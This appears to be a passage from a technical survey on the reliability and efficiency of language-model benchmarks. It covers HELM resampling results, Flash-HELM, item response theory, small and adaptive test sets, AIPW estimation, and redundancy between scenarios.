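The correlations are weak evidence that seemingly related datasets are unrelated. In the full matrix, which Perlitz and colleagues include in the conference version of their paper, the average Kendall's tau is about 0.09 both between pairs of MMLU subjects and between pairs of Civil Comments parts. But nearly all the other values are close to zero too. Two versions of the same web-search task, MS MARCO, have a correlation of only 0.11, which is surprisingly low for 37 models that differed greatly in overall strength. Many of the models may have been close to guessing on these datasets, which would make their order mostly noise, or there may be a mistake in the calculation.

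Ungrouping also changes what the ranking measures. With grouping, RAFT and Civil Comments each have a sixteenth of the weight. Without it, they account for 20 of the 40 datasets, so half of the ranking would depend on short-text classification and toxicity detection. The list of 40 also includes two news summarisation datasets twice, once for each of two hardware settings, with identical rankings, so ungrouping would unintentionally double their weight. The lower error rate makes the ranking more reliable, but a reader who accepts HELM's classification of uses has good reason to reject ungrouping because of these weights. Perlitz and colleagues suggest that a benchmark can still report a score for each scenario and leave the groups out of the overall calculation, which keeps the detail available but does not correct the weights.

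### Different examples

When the team kept the scenarios and redrew the examples, only the order of the top two models changed too often to be reliable, even with all of HELM's examples. The conference version says that in HELM's current state, "discussing the top model is pointless".

The number of examples needed to compare two models depends on how far apart they are in the ranking. Direct neighbours often swapped places even with the full computation. A quarter of the computation was enough to bring the average error rate under 5% for models two places apart, and a hundredth or less was enough for models four or more places apart. With the minimum number of examples, the models already fell into groups of about two to five whose members the benchmark could not separate. A few hundred examples per scenario reduced the groups to about two models each, and using all the examples did not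 reduce them further.

HELM's *Efficient Benchmarking*, a tutorial on adding a model to the leaderboard cheaply, gives the trade-off in a form that a user can apply directly:

| Examples per scenario | 95% interval for a model's rank | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±5 places | 400 times |
| 20 | ±4 | 200 times |
| 50 | ±3 | 80 times |
| 200 | ±2 | 20 times |
| 1,000 | ±1 | 4 times |
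| All | ±1 | none |

Running ten examples from each of 16 scenarios takes 160 model calls, compared with roughly 68,000 for the full set. A model that ranks 15th on those 160 calls probably belongs between 10th and 20th. That is precise enough to show whether a new model is among the best or the worst, with far fewer calls. According to a footnote to the table, the intervals are very conservative estimates, and no option was ever off by more than two places in the team's own experiments.

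The intervals cover only the error from the choice of examples, with HELM's 16 scenarios held fixed. The ±1 in the last row therefore does not mean that a model's general standing is known to within one place. A different set of scenarios would have moved the average model by about two or three places, and some models by more.

The tutorial works only with version 0.3.0 of the original HELM leaderboard, and it compares one new model with the stored results of the old ones. The HELM framework has since added a more elaborate way to evaluate models on fewer examples, an adaptive test that Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) developed in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*.

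### Varying the prompts as well

HELM's three sets of demonstrations were too few to bootstrap, so Perlitz and colleagues compared HELM's method, which runs every example with every prompt, with drawing a random combination of example and prompt for each call. Both methods used the same number of calls.

A simple calculation shows why the random draw should do better. Let v_e be the variance between examples, v_p the variance between prompts and v_r the remaining noise. With C calls, the variance of a model's average score is

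full crossing with three prompts: v_e/(C/3) + v_p/3 + v_r/C

new example and new prompt in every call: v_e/C + v_p/C + v_r/C

Crossing uses three calls on each example, so it covers only a third as many examples. Its second term also stays the same as the budget grows, because it never uses more than three prompts. This matters most on scenarios where the choice of demonstrations has a large effect.

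HELM's data allowed only part of this improvement because the random draws had to use the same three prompts, but they still covered more examples. With three prompts, 1,000 examples make 3,000 combinations. A budget of 1,000 calls covers 333 examples if each one runs with every prompt, but about 700 if the calls are a random third of the combinations. In the team's results, random drawing was more reliable, and it cut computation by more than half without reducing reliability. They expect a larger gain with more prompts. However, an evaluator can no longer tell which example or prompt caused a model to fail, which matters for debugging a model but not for ranking it.

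From this they draw the general rule of varying everything at once instead of one thing at a time. Choshen, one of the study's co-authors, summarizes the advice in a 2023 talk, *Efficient Evaluation for Efficient Training*, as using more datasets and prompts, with fewer examples and repetitions.

### Instability that no sample size can cure

Mean win rates can also change when nobody redraws anything. In the earlier example, adding model C (9, 9, 9) pulled A (10, 10, 10) level with B (12, 12, 8), and the effect grows with the number of weak models. If k copies of C are in the comparison, B's mean win rate stays at 2/3, while A's is

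(3k + 1) / (3k + 3)

A's mean win rate is 1/3 with no copies, 2/3 with one and 0.93 with nine. A beats every copy on every scenario, whereas B loses to all of them on the third. The size of B's lead on the first two scenarios has no effect, because a win by two points counts the same as a win by 20.

A developer could exploit this by submitting many near-copies of its own model, each with one extra mistake per scenario. Perlitz and colleagues don't expect anyone to do so deliberately.

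Missing results can distort the ranking too. HELM averages a model's win rate over only the scenarios where the model has a score. Suppose one model has win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three scenarios, and another has 0.8 on all three. The second ranks higher, with an average of 0.8 against 0.6. If the first model's result on the third scenario is missing, its average rises to 0.9 and it ranks higher instead. More examples would not help in any of these cases, and more scenarios would help only indirectly.

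### Flash-HELM

The team turned their results into a procedure for ranking a new model, Flash-HELM, which assumes that exact places matter more at the top of a leaderboard than at the bottom. Few readers care whether a model is 27th or 31st. The procedure therefore tests every model on a few examples first and continues only with those that look good:

| Round | Examples per scenario | Margin of error in rank | Tier that the round is meant to settle |
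|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | ±4 | 20th and below |
| 2 | 50 | ±3 | 10th to 19th |
| 3 | 200 | ±2 | 5th to 9th |
| 4 | 1,000 | ±1 | 2nd to 4th |
| 5 | All | ±1 | 1st |

After each round, the evaluator compares the model's provisional rank with the tier for that round. A model in 30th place after 20 examples per scenario is almost certainly in the bottom tier, so testing stops after 320 calls. A model in 8th place goes on to the second round.

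The stopping rule in the conference version adds the margin of error to a model's rank and stops testing if the sum reaches the start of the tier. This seems backwards. Testing would stop for a model ranked 16th after the first round, because 16 + 4 is 20, even though its true rank could be 12th. If the second-best tier starts at 2nd place, testing would also stop for a model ranked first in round four, because 1 + 1 is 2, and no model would ever reach round five. Subtracting the margin fits the purpose better. Testing would then stop in the first round only for models ranked 24th or lower, which belong in the bottom tier even at the favourable end of the margin. This would save less computation, since more models would go on to later rounds.

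The team tried the procedure on seven models that joined HELM in version 0.2.3 and were not part of the earlier analysis: GPT-3.5, three sizes of AI21 Labs' J2, two Palmyra models and RedPajama. Flash-HELM placed them very close to their full HELM ranks, within the stated margins, while using 20 to 200 times less computation. Seven models, three of them from one family, are a small test. Comparing against the full HELM ranks is also a lenient test, because Flash-HELM uses the same 16 scenarios and so shares any error from that choice of scenarios.

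### How well the bootstrap supports the conclusion

A bootstrap draw of 16 scenarios contains only about ten different ones on average, since 16 × (1 − (15/16)¹⁶) is 10.3. A mean win rate is an average over scenarios, so this repetition does not make the redraws less stable than real benchmarks of 16 scenarios. The repeated scenarios give the redraws roughly the right amount of variation, though the variance is slightly too small, at 15/16 of the standard estimate.

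A larger distortion makes HELM look too stable. Every redraw consists of HELM's own scenarios, so it agrees with HELM partly by construction. Even if the scenarios had nothing in common and the overall ranking were pure luck, Kendall's tau between HELM and a redraw would still be about 0.5. A rough calculation treats each score as the sum of a model's general ability and an independent, normally distributed departure for each scenario. Under that assumption, two benchmarks with 16 separately chosen scenarios each would agree at only about 0.7, compared with the observed 0.81. The 0.81 is closer to the agreement between HELM and an ideal benchmark that covers every possible scenario.

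The assumption that scenarios are interchangeable has the opposite effect, probably making the ranking look less stable than it would be under a careful second selection. HELM's core set has nine question-answering scenarios but only one each for toxicity detection, sentiment analysis and the mixed classification tasks. A random redraw omits any given scenario 36% of the time, so about three quarters of redraws lack at least one of these three uses. Anyone following HELM's taxonomy would have included all three.

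Perlitz and colleagues consider the assumption mild, but they accept that builders who divide datasets into meaningful scenarios for the sake of validity would also want those scenarios to vary by task, domain and skill. Resampling could imitate this by replacing each scenario only with another of the same task type, such as one question-answering scenario with another. HELM has too few scenarios for this, because some task types contain only one.

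Larger benchmarks allow such comparisons. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies three kinds of resampling to the programming tasks of SWE-bench. The first draws tasks from the whole pool, which is right if tasks are independent. The second keeps each repository's share of tasks fixed, which is right if a new version of the benchmark would keep the same mix of repositories. The third shifts all the tasks from a repository together, which is right if tasks from one repository favour the same models, and it can change the models' ranks. Choosing between these methods means making an assumption about what a new version would look like, which cannot be determined from the data.

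The study compares the effect of redrawing 16 scenarios with the effect of redrawing tens of thousands of examples, and a sample of 16 would vary more in almost any field. The comparison identifies the set of scenarios as the weaker part of HELM as it stood in 2023. It does not establish whether a benchmark builder should add scenarios or examples next, because a new scenario costs more than an extra example.

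Keeping four of HELM's 16 scenarios takes about a quarter of the full benchmark's compute, if the scenarios are of similar size, and so does keeping all 16 with 1,000 examples each. Cutting the scenarios greatly reduces reliability, whereas cutting the examples leaves ranks accurate to about one place relative to full HELM. The advice to cut examples before scenarios therefore has good support, but the advice to add scenarios depends on extrapolation, because resampling can only draw on the 16 existing scenarios.

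New scenarios might also resemble the old ones. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims that a model is state of the art, accepts that more tasks would stabilise a ranking if the tasks were independent. But it argues that they rarely are, because tasks in one benchmark often share data sources and design choices. It recommends reporting the limits of a result instead of building ever larger benchmarks.

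The ranking that the study uses as its reference is an estimate. Perlitz and colleagues acknowledge that a method that appears to miss by three places may have missed by two, or by four. They answer that reliability avoids this problem because it compares possible versions of a benchmark with one another, so no one has to know which is true. That answer fits the general idea of reliability better than it fits the formula, which compares each redraw with HELM's original choice. It also doesn't help Flash-HELM or the table of ranks, because both use the full HELM result as the target and so show how little computation it takes to reproduce that result, including its errors.

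All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and Perlitz and colleagues warn that their numbers could change if models change drastically or some datasets become redundant. Even without such changes, a difference in rank is hard to interpret without knowing how many models are ranked and how close their scores are. If developers added many similar models, each model would move more places in every resample, and an error of ten places might matter less among a thousand models than it did among about 40. Differences in score are easier to apply to another leaderboard than differences in rank.

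Researchers have since used similar methods on other leaderboards. Hardy and colleagues, whose variance estimates supported spreading tasks across several agent benchmarks, also drew random subsets of the tasks 500 times and measured how far the rankings agreed. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) ranks embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. It ranks them for each language and task under many combinations of datasets and ranking formulas, and most strongly recommends models whose rank stays stable when both change. It therefore tests together two weaknesses that Perlitz and colleagues studied separately, the choice of datasets and the mean win rate. Some combinations of language and task have too few datasets to run the test.

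A bootstrap reuses a benchmark's existing questions, so it could overstate how well a small sample would perform on new ones. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) checked this by choosing small sets of examples from one part of a test and comparing the resulting ranking of models with their ranking on a held-out part. Its measure is the smallest difference in accuracy between models that a small set can reliably detect. This difference was nearly the same on new questions as on old ones when the examples were drawn from the whole benchmark, but it grew by up to 1.2 percentage points when they were drawn from each subject separately. With 100 examples from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, every selection method could detect a difference of five points on new questions. That is enough to place a model roughly, as the HELM results suggested, but two leading models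 often differ by less.

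## How few examples can stand in for a whole test set

On HELM, 200 random examples per scenario were enough to place a model within about two ranks. Since 2023, researchers have tried to use fewer, either by choosing the examples carefully or by predicting the model's answers to the ones they leave out. Both approaches start from a table of past results, with a row for each model, a column for each question, and a 1 or 0 for a right or wrong answer. Public leaderboards supply such tables for thousands of models.

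The studies estimate different things, so their main results are hard to compare. Most estimate a model's score on the full test and report the error in percentage points. Some estimate only how models rank, and one predicts whether a model will answer a particular unseen question correctly.

### Random and stratified samples

The simplest method, and the baseline that more complex methods have to beat, is to draw n questions at random and report the share that the model gets right. It needs no past results. For a model with a true accuracy of 70%, 100 questions give a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points, and an average absolute error of about 3.7 points.

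Stratified sampling takes equal numbers of questions from each part of a test, as Perlitz and colleagues did with HELM's subscenarios. With 100 questions and MMLU's 57 subjects, 43 subjects supply two questions each and 14 supply one, so the sample can't happen to come mostly from easy subjects. If the model's accuracy varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 15 points, stratifying lowers the standard error only slightly, from 4.6 to 4.3 points, because most of the error comes from which questions are drawn within each subject.

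### Grouping questions by which models get them right

If nearly every model that answers one question correctly also answers another correctly, asking both is wasteful. Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) used this idea to choose questions in *Anchor Points*. They recorded the probability that each of a set of past models gave to the right answer on each question, and treated two questions as similar if these probabilities were correlated across models. A clustering algorithm then divided the test into groups of similar questions and picked the most central question in each group as its anchor point.

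A new model answers only the anchor points, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its group. If three anchor points represent 50%, 30% and 20% of a test, a model that gets the first and last right scores 70%. Vivek and colleagues used the model's probability for the right answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong. This provides more information per question but requires access to those probabilities.

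They tried the method on 87 combinations of model and prompt and six language-classification tasks from GLUE. They used ten combinations as the past models and tried to rank the other 77. Averaged over sets of one to 30 questions, Kendall's tau with the full ranking was about 0.61 for anchor points and 0.53 for random questions. It was only 0.33 when a general-purpose text encoder was used to choose questions by similarity of wording. Models can behave quite differently on questions that look alike. On MMLU, high-school and college physics shared more vocabulary than any other pair of subjects examined, but the models' results on questions from the two subjects were often not closely similar.

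Vivek and colleagues report that the benefit levels off as the set approaches 100 questions, that larger sets can do worse than random ones, and that some models don't follow the pattern of the past models at all. They offered the method as a low-compute signal during development, not as a replacement for large benchmarks. The models and tasks are now outdated, but many later methods build on the idea. In *SparseEval*, for example, Zhang, Guo and colleagues treat the choice of anchors as a sparse optimisation problem.

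### Item response theory

Clustering does not take into account that some questions are harder than others. A model that gets 60 of 100 hard questions right is better than one that gets 60 of 100 easy ones right. Item response theory (IRT), which exam designers use for tests such as the SAT and GRE, separates the ability of the test taker from the properties of the questions. In its one-parameter form, the probability of a right answer is

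P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. An ability one unit higher gives 73%, and two units higher gives 88%.

The two-parameter form adds the question's discrimination, a:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Discrimination (a) is how sharply a model's chance of answering a question correctly rises with its ability. When a = 2, one extra unit of ability raises that chance to 88%. When a is close to zero, strong and weak models do about equally well, so the question is nearly useless for telling them apart.

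An evaluator first estimates a and b for every question from the past models' answers. With those values fixed, a few answers from a new model are enough for a first estimate of its ability. Take three questions with difficulties −1, 0 and 1, and a model that gets the two easier ones right. In the one-parameter form, the most likely θ is the one at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number, 2:

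1/(1 + e^(−(θ + 1))) + 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) + 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − 1))) = 2

The left side is 1.5 at θ = 0 and 2.11 at θ = 1. It reaches 2 at about θ = 0.80.

We can now use the estimate to predict how the model would do on the questions it wasn't given. Suppose a quarter of them have difficulty −1 and three quarters have difficulty 1. At θ = 0.80, the model has an 86% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 45% chance on a hard one, so its predicted accuracy is 55%. The plain average of the three answers is higher, at 67%, because those three questions were easier than the test as a whole.

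A question's discrimination, a, affects the ability estimate. If the hardest question has a = 2 and the others have a = 1, a model that misses only the hardest question gets an ability of 0.52, while a model that misses only the middle one gets 1.31. Both have two right answers, so the one-parameter form would give each 0.80. The estimates differ here because the hardest question separates strong models from weak ones more sharply.

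Three answers leave a model's ability very uncertain. The information from one question is a² × P × (1 − P), and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. In the one-parameter example, the total is 0.58 and the standard error is 1.3, so the true ability could easily be anywhere from −1.8 to 3.4. A standard error of 0.2 requires a total of 25. With a = 1, that takes 100 questions if their difficulty exactly matches the model's ability, but about 550 if they are all three units too easy or too hard. With a = 2 and well-matched questions, it takes only 25. Most of the savings that researchers report come from choosing questions with a high a and a difficulty close to the model's ability.

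### Small test sets from 2024

Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) combined clustering with item response theory (IRT) in *tinyBenchmarks*. They described each model by several abilities instead of one, since a model can be good at history and bad at algebra, and used the data to choose between 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities. They then grouped questions with similar IRT parameters and kept the question nearest the centre of each group, which reduced MMLU's 14,000 questions to 100.

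They estimate a model's full score in two ways. One is the weighted score on the 100 anchor questions. The other adds up the model's real answers to those 100 and its predicted chances on the remaining 13,900. The final figure is a mixture:

estimate = λ × score on the chosen questions + (1 − λ) × IRT estimate

For n randomly chosen questions, the weight is

λ = B² / (σ²/n + B²)

where σ² is the typical variance of answers to single questions and B is the typical error of the IRT prediction on past models. If σ² is 0.2 and B is three points, λ is 0.31 with 100 questions and 0.82 with 1,000. The real answers therefore dominate as they accumulate. For anchor questions, whose weighted score varies less, Polo and colleagues divide σ² by four.

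Polo and colleagues used results for 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and held back a quarter of the models for testing. When they chose the test models at random, estimates of MMLU scores from 100 questions were off by about 2 points on average, and by less than 4 points for all but one of the 99 test models. The average error was still about 2 points when they tested on the most recent quarter instead. They also tried 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology and finance. Clustering on right and wrong answers worked noticeably worse for these models, while the IRT version was only slightly less accurate.

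Going from 14,000 questions to 100 is a 140-fold reduction, but random sampling alone would achieve most of it. A random sample of about 330 questions would also have an average error of 2 points for a model with 70% accuracy. The method therefore needs about a third as many questions as random sampling for the same average error.

Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, had far more past results, from over 5,000 models, and compressed all six tests on the same leaderboard together. They doubted that 395 models were enough to fit up to 15 abilities, so they used one ability per test. Their procedure had four steps:

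1. Remove questions that almost every model got right or that had no relation to the total score.
2. Draw 10,000 random subsets of each test and keep the 350 questions that best predicted the full score.
3. Fit an IRT model to these, divide the range of abilities into bands, and keep the most informative question for each band.
4. Fit a curve that converts the ability estimates back into scores.

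This left 858 of 28,632 questions, between 93 and 237 per test. The root mean square error, which penalises large misses more heavily than the average error does, was 1.24 points for a single test and 0.58 for the average of all six. For MMLU, the error was 1.74 points using the 96 chosen questions alone and 1.43 when they were combined with the answers to the other five tests. The best of 10,000 random sets of 96 questions had an error of 1.91 points, so choosing questions by information lowered the error by only about 9%.

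The rank correlation with the full leaderboard average was 0.998, mostly because the models' scores varied so widely. If scores have a standard deviation of about ten points, an error of 0.58 points would still give a correlation of 0.998. The same error would put two models half a point apart in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, if their errors are independent.

A very small public test is also easier to cheat on. Kipnis and colleagues trained a small Llama model on one version of their set, and its score rose by 7.6 points on that version and by 2.0 points on a second version with different questions. They publish both versions partly for this reason.

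*100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) presents a method for predicting whether a model will answer a specific new question correctly, before anyone has graded an answer, so that a user can avoid relying on the model where it is likely to fail. Despite the title, the purpose is not to shrink a test. A new model answers 100 reference questions, and a classifier then combines those results with a numerical representation of the new question's text to predict success or failure.

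They tested the classifier on part of HELM Lite and on 22 reasoning datasets. For the reasoning data, they fitted it with OpenAI's models up to GPT-3.5 and tested it on four versions of the much stronger GPT-4. On new questions of familiar kinds, it did nearly as well as classifiers built separately for each model from thousands of its answers. On unfamiliar kinds of question, every method got worse, and some were of little use. Randomly chosen reference questions worked about as well as carefully chosen ones. The score measured whether the classifier gave higher probabilities to the questions that the model would get right. A classifier can do this even if all its probabilities are far too low, so the results don't show that 100 answers are enough to estimate a stronger model's overall score.

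### Two hundred times less data

In *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compress a test set by first discarding questions that resemble others in wording or in which models get them right. They then use a genetic algorithm to search for a small set that predicts the full results. The algorithm starts with random sets, scores each by how well it predicts those results, combines the best ones, makes a few random swaps and repeats. Finally, they estimate how much each question contributes to the prediction and search again among questions with high, low and randomly chosen contributions.

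The root mean square errors below, in percentage points, come from their experiments. All the methods, including the random one, use a fitted curve to convert the result on the small set into a full score.

| Test and number of questions | Random choice | metabench procedure | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, 50 | 2.57 | 2.43 | 2.26 |
| HellaSwag, 200 | 1.20 | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| MMLU, 100 | 2.29 | 2.09 | 1.83 |
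| MMLU, 500 | 1.17 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K, 500 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.38 |

The factor of 200 refers to cutting HellaSwag, a test about how everyday situations continue, from 10,000 questions to 50. With 50 questions, the elaborate search improves on random choice by only 0.3 points. Its advantage is much larger with several hundred.

According to the abstract, 95% of models stay within 5% of their true rank when the test is 200 times smaller, but the margin in the body of the paper is 10%. In a list of 1,000 models, those margins are 50 and 100 places. Either would be small enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but too large to identify the best. To keep every model within 5% of its true rank, Wang and colleagues needed 400 questions, a twenty-fifth of the full test.

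### Choosing the next question from the answers so far

All these methods give every model the same small set. But a question that separates two weak models may be trivial for a strong one, and 100 questions well matched to a model's ability can be as informative as 550 badly matched ones. Flash-HELM varies how many questions a model gets, while adaptive testing, which is common in computerised exams for people, also varies which questions it gets.

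Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted a two-parameter IRT model to 102 models' past results on each of six tests. Every new model starts with the same question. After each answer, the software re-estimates the model's ability and picks the unused question that is most informative at that ability, so questions get harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one. Testing stops after a fixed number of questions or once the standard error is small enough. Early in one model's training, 20 HellaSwag questions were enough to reach the chosen precision, but midway through training it took more than 80.

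The experiments tested six models during training, using 61 to 94 saved versions of each. Developers test models constantly during training, so the cost of testing matters, and noisy scores make it hard to see whether a model is improving. The experiments measured how well a model's result on one test predicted its rank on another test of the same skill. They also measured how much the curve of its scores jumped up and down during training, with a value of about 1 for a curve that only rises.

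| Method | Rank error, 50 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Fluctuation, 50 questions | Fluctuation, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain accuracy | 15.2 | 9.1 | 19.1 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, IRT ability | 11.1 | 8.4 | 15.7 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, IRT ability | 8.8 | 8.3 | 6.5 | 4.9 |

Fifty adaptively chosen questions predicted models' ranks slightly better than 500 random ones. Scoring models by ability instead of accuracy produced more than half of the improvement in rank prediction with 50 questions, and adaptive selection produced most of the improvement in steadiness. With 500 questions, the three methods predicted ranks about equally well.

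Hofmann and colleagues confirmed others' criticism that earlier IRT-based sets can make results less stable. The 100 questions from tinyBenchmarks gave a fluctuation of 30.5, compared with 19.8 for 100 random questions. The adaptive test reduced it to 6.1, so they attribute the instability to the fixed sets rather than to IRT. The adaptive test also avoids questions with wrong reference answers, because these questions tend to have low discrimination. On average, a random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones, and an adaptive set contained 0.01.

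IRT needs past answers to every question, which a new dataset doesn't have. Truong and colleagues, whose adaptive test is now part of the HELM software, avoid this problem by training a model to predict a question's difficulty from its text. They call this amortised evaluation, because the work of training the predictor is spread over all later questions. They also train a model to write new questions at a requested difficulty, so that an adaptive test doesn't run out of suitable ones.

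Adaptive testing makes it harder to compare two models. They may answer largely different questions, so an evaluator can no longer pair their answers, and the comparison depends on the IRT model estimating the questions' difficulty correctly. Using one ability per test is also a strong simplification, but Hofmann and colleagues got worse results both with several abilities per test and with a single ability for all six tests. Researchers are still trying to estimate abilities shared across tests efficiently, as in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026).

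### Models unlike the earlier ones

People usually run a benchmark because a new model may be better than the existing ones. The methods above use existing models to learn which questions matter, and most of the studies tested them on a random selection of models from the same period. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested them on new models that were stronger.

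They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with complete results for at least 84 models on each. In the easier experiment, a random three quarters of the models served as past models and the rest as new ones. In the harder one, the past models were the worst half and the new ones were the best 30%. The table gives the average error in a model's score, in percentage points.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
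|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Weighted anchor points | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks estimator | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Corrected random sample (AIPW) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For similar models, most of the methods beat plain random sampling, but careful selection of questions contributed little to the improvement. Drawing 50 questions at random and fitting a regression that predicts the full score from the answers did better than anchor points or IRT. Trying 10,000 random sets and keeping the best lowered the average error only from 2.9 to 2.7 points.

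With stronger models, the regression was off by 13.6 points, three times the error of a plain average. A regression fitted to models that score between 30% and 60% pulls its predictions towards that range, even for a model that scores 85%. More questions barely help, because this is a bias rather than sampling error. Quadrupling the number of questions more than halved the error of the random sample but lowered the regression's only from 13.6 to 11.1 points. In general, errors were larger when a new model's pattern of right and wrong answers was less like that of the past models.

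The exception is a method that Zhang and colleagues adapted from medical and social statistics, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). It starts with the plain average on n random questions and uses predictions only to correct for an unusually easy or hard draw. For a test of N questions,

estimate = score on the n questions + (N − n)/N × (average prediction for the untested questions − average prediction for the tested ones)

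Suppose a model gets 60% of 50 questions right, out of a test of 1,000. A predictor based on past models gives it an average chance of 58% on those 50 and 54% on the other 950. The 50 questions seem slightly easier than the rest, so the estimate for the whole test falls to 60 − 0.95 × 4, or 56.2%. If the predictor underrates the model by ten points on every question, the error cancels because the adjustment uses only the difference between the two averages. This method, AIPW, beat random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks even for stronger models, but by an average of only 13% with 50 questions and 2% with 200.

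Zhang and colleagues add that no method beats random sampling with twice as many questions, even among similar models, but their averages don't support this for the smallest sets. Regression with 50 questions has an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for a random sample of 100. The claim is roughly true at the next size, where the best method has an error of 2.0 points with 100 questions and random sampling has 2.1 with 200. Prediction helps about as much as doubling or tripling a random sample, which a builder can do without any past results.

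### How serious the objection is

The harder experiment is deliberately severe because it leaves out the 20% of models between the worst half and the best 30%, whereas a real evaluator would add the newest results to the table before testing the next model. Polo and colleagues anticipated extrapolation errors and recommend refreshing the questions and IRT parameters regularly. Hofmann and colleagues give the same advice because questions that no past model answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty, so an adaptive test can't distinguish among them when a stronger model arrives. Refreshing the table means running the full test on some new models, so the saving applies to the many models tested between refreshes.

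The methods also fail to different degrees. For stronger models, the tinyBenchmarks estimator was 0.1 points worse than random sampling with 50 questions and 0.5 points worse with 200. It lost its advantage but did not fail as badly as the regressions, because its estimate still includes part of the real score. This is compatible with the good results of Polo and colleagues on recent models, because a model released a few weeks later is often no stronger than the earlier ones. Kipnis and colleagues expected new models to resemble their 5,000 old ones, but they left a test on later releases to future work. Wang and colleagues did not test their genetic search on later releases either.

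*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes a method meant to reduce the need for a complete table of past results. The method compares models by the content of their stored responses, even if they answered different questions. The paper proves that it needs no more queries than methods that use only answers to shared questions, and the experiments go down to a single query per model and task. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a way to decide when to trust a predicted score, based on features of the benchmark and the model and on how much several predictors disagree. An evaluator can then run the real test where the prediction looks doubtful.

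These methods reduce only the part of a holistic benchmark's error that comes from examples. The best of them cut that part by about a third for similar models. In the earlier illustration, with 16 scenarios of 100 examples each, that would lower the standard error only from 2.5 points to 2.2. Most of the methods also need answers to the full test from dozens or hundreds of models, and a newly added scenario doesn't have those. A builder who wants more breadth will therefore often have to start with random questions, perhaps 100 or 200, and can shrink the set once enough results exist.

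The errors in this table refer to different targets, so they are comparable only where the measure is the same.

| Method | Benchmark | Examples kept | Error | Tested on newer or stronger models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor points, Vivek and colleagues | Six GLUE tasks | 1 to 30 per task | Kendall's tau about 0.61 (random: 0.53) | No, random split |
| tinyBenchmarks, Polo and colleagues | MMLU | 100 of 14,000 | About 2 points on average | Yes, the most recent quarter |
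| metabench, Kipnis and colleagues | Six leaderboard tests | 858 of 28,632 | 1.24 points per test, 0.58 for the average (root mean square) | No, random split |
| Reference questions, Pacchiardi and colleagues | HELM Lite and 22 reasoning datasets | 100 | Predicts single answers, not scores | Yes, GPT-4 from older models |
| Genetic search, Wang and colleagues | HellaSwag | 50 of 10,000 | 2.26 points (root mean square) | No, random split |
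| Adaptive testing, Hofmann and colleagues | Six leaderboard tests | 50 per test | 8.8 places in rank (random: 15.2) | New models, but not stronger ones |
| Plain random sample, Zhang and colleagues | 19 benchmarks | 100 | 3.3 points on average, 3.1 for stronger models | Yes, the best 30% |
| AIPW, Zhang and colleagues | 19 benchmarks | 100 | 2.3 points on average, 2.8 for stronger models | Yes, the best 30% |

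## Whether scenarios repeat one another

Test sets can shrink because many of their examples give the same information about the models as other examples do. Scenarios can repeat one another in the same way. If a model's rank on science questions follows almost entirely from its rank on mathematics problems, a benchmark with both measures little more than a benchmark with only one of them. Several groups have looked for this redundancy in published scores, and most found a lot of it. That seems to contradict Perlitz and colleagues, who found that a different choice of scenarios would quite likely have changed HELM's ranking.

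### How to measure the overlap

The simplest measure is the rank correlation between two benchmarks over the same models. Most of the studies below use Spearman's version, the ordinary correlation coefficient calculated on ranks instead of scores. Like Kendall's tau, it runs from −1 to 1.

A benchmark can also overlap with several others without closely matching any one of them. To detect this, an analyst fits a regression that predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on all the others, then tests it on models left out of the fitting. The test gives R², the share of the variance in those models' scores that the regression explains. If R² is close to 1, the benchmark adds almost no information beyond what the others already provide.

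Factor analysis, a standard tool in research on human intelligence, explains scores on many tests by a few hidden abilities, or factors. A test's loading on a factor measures how strongly its scores depend on that ability. When one factor accounts for most of the variance in scores, the tests largely rank models the same way.

Effective dimension turns the whole pattern of correlations into one number. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, took the formula from physics and neuroscience:

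effective dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ (lambda) is the variance of the models' scores along one of several uncorrelated directions. Take two benchmarks with equally spread scores and a correlation of r. The two directions are the sum of a model's scores, which reflects its overall strength, and the difference between them, which reflects what it is relatively good at. Their variances are in the proportion 1 + r to 1 − r, so

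effective dimension = 2² / ((1 + r)² + (1 − r)²) = 2 / (1 + r²)

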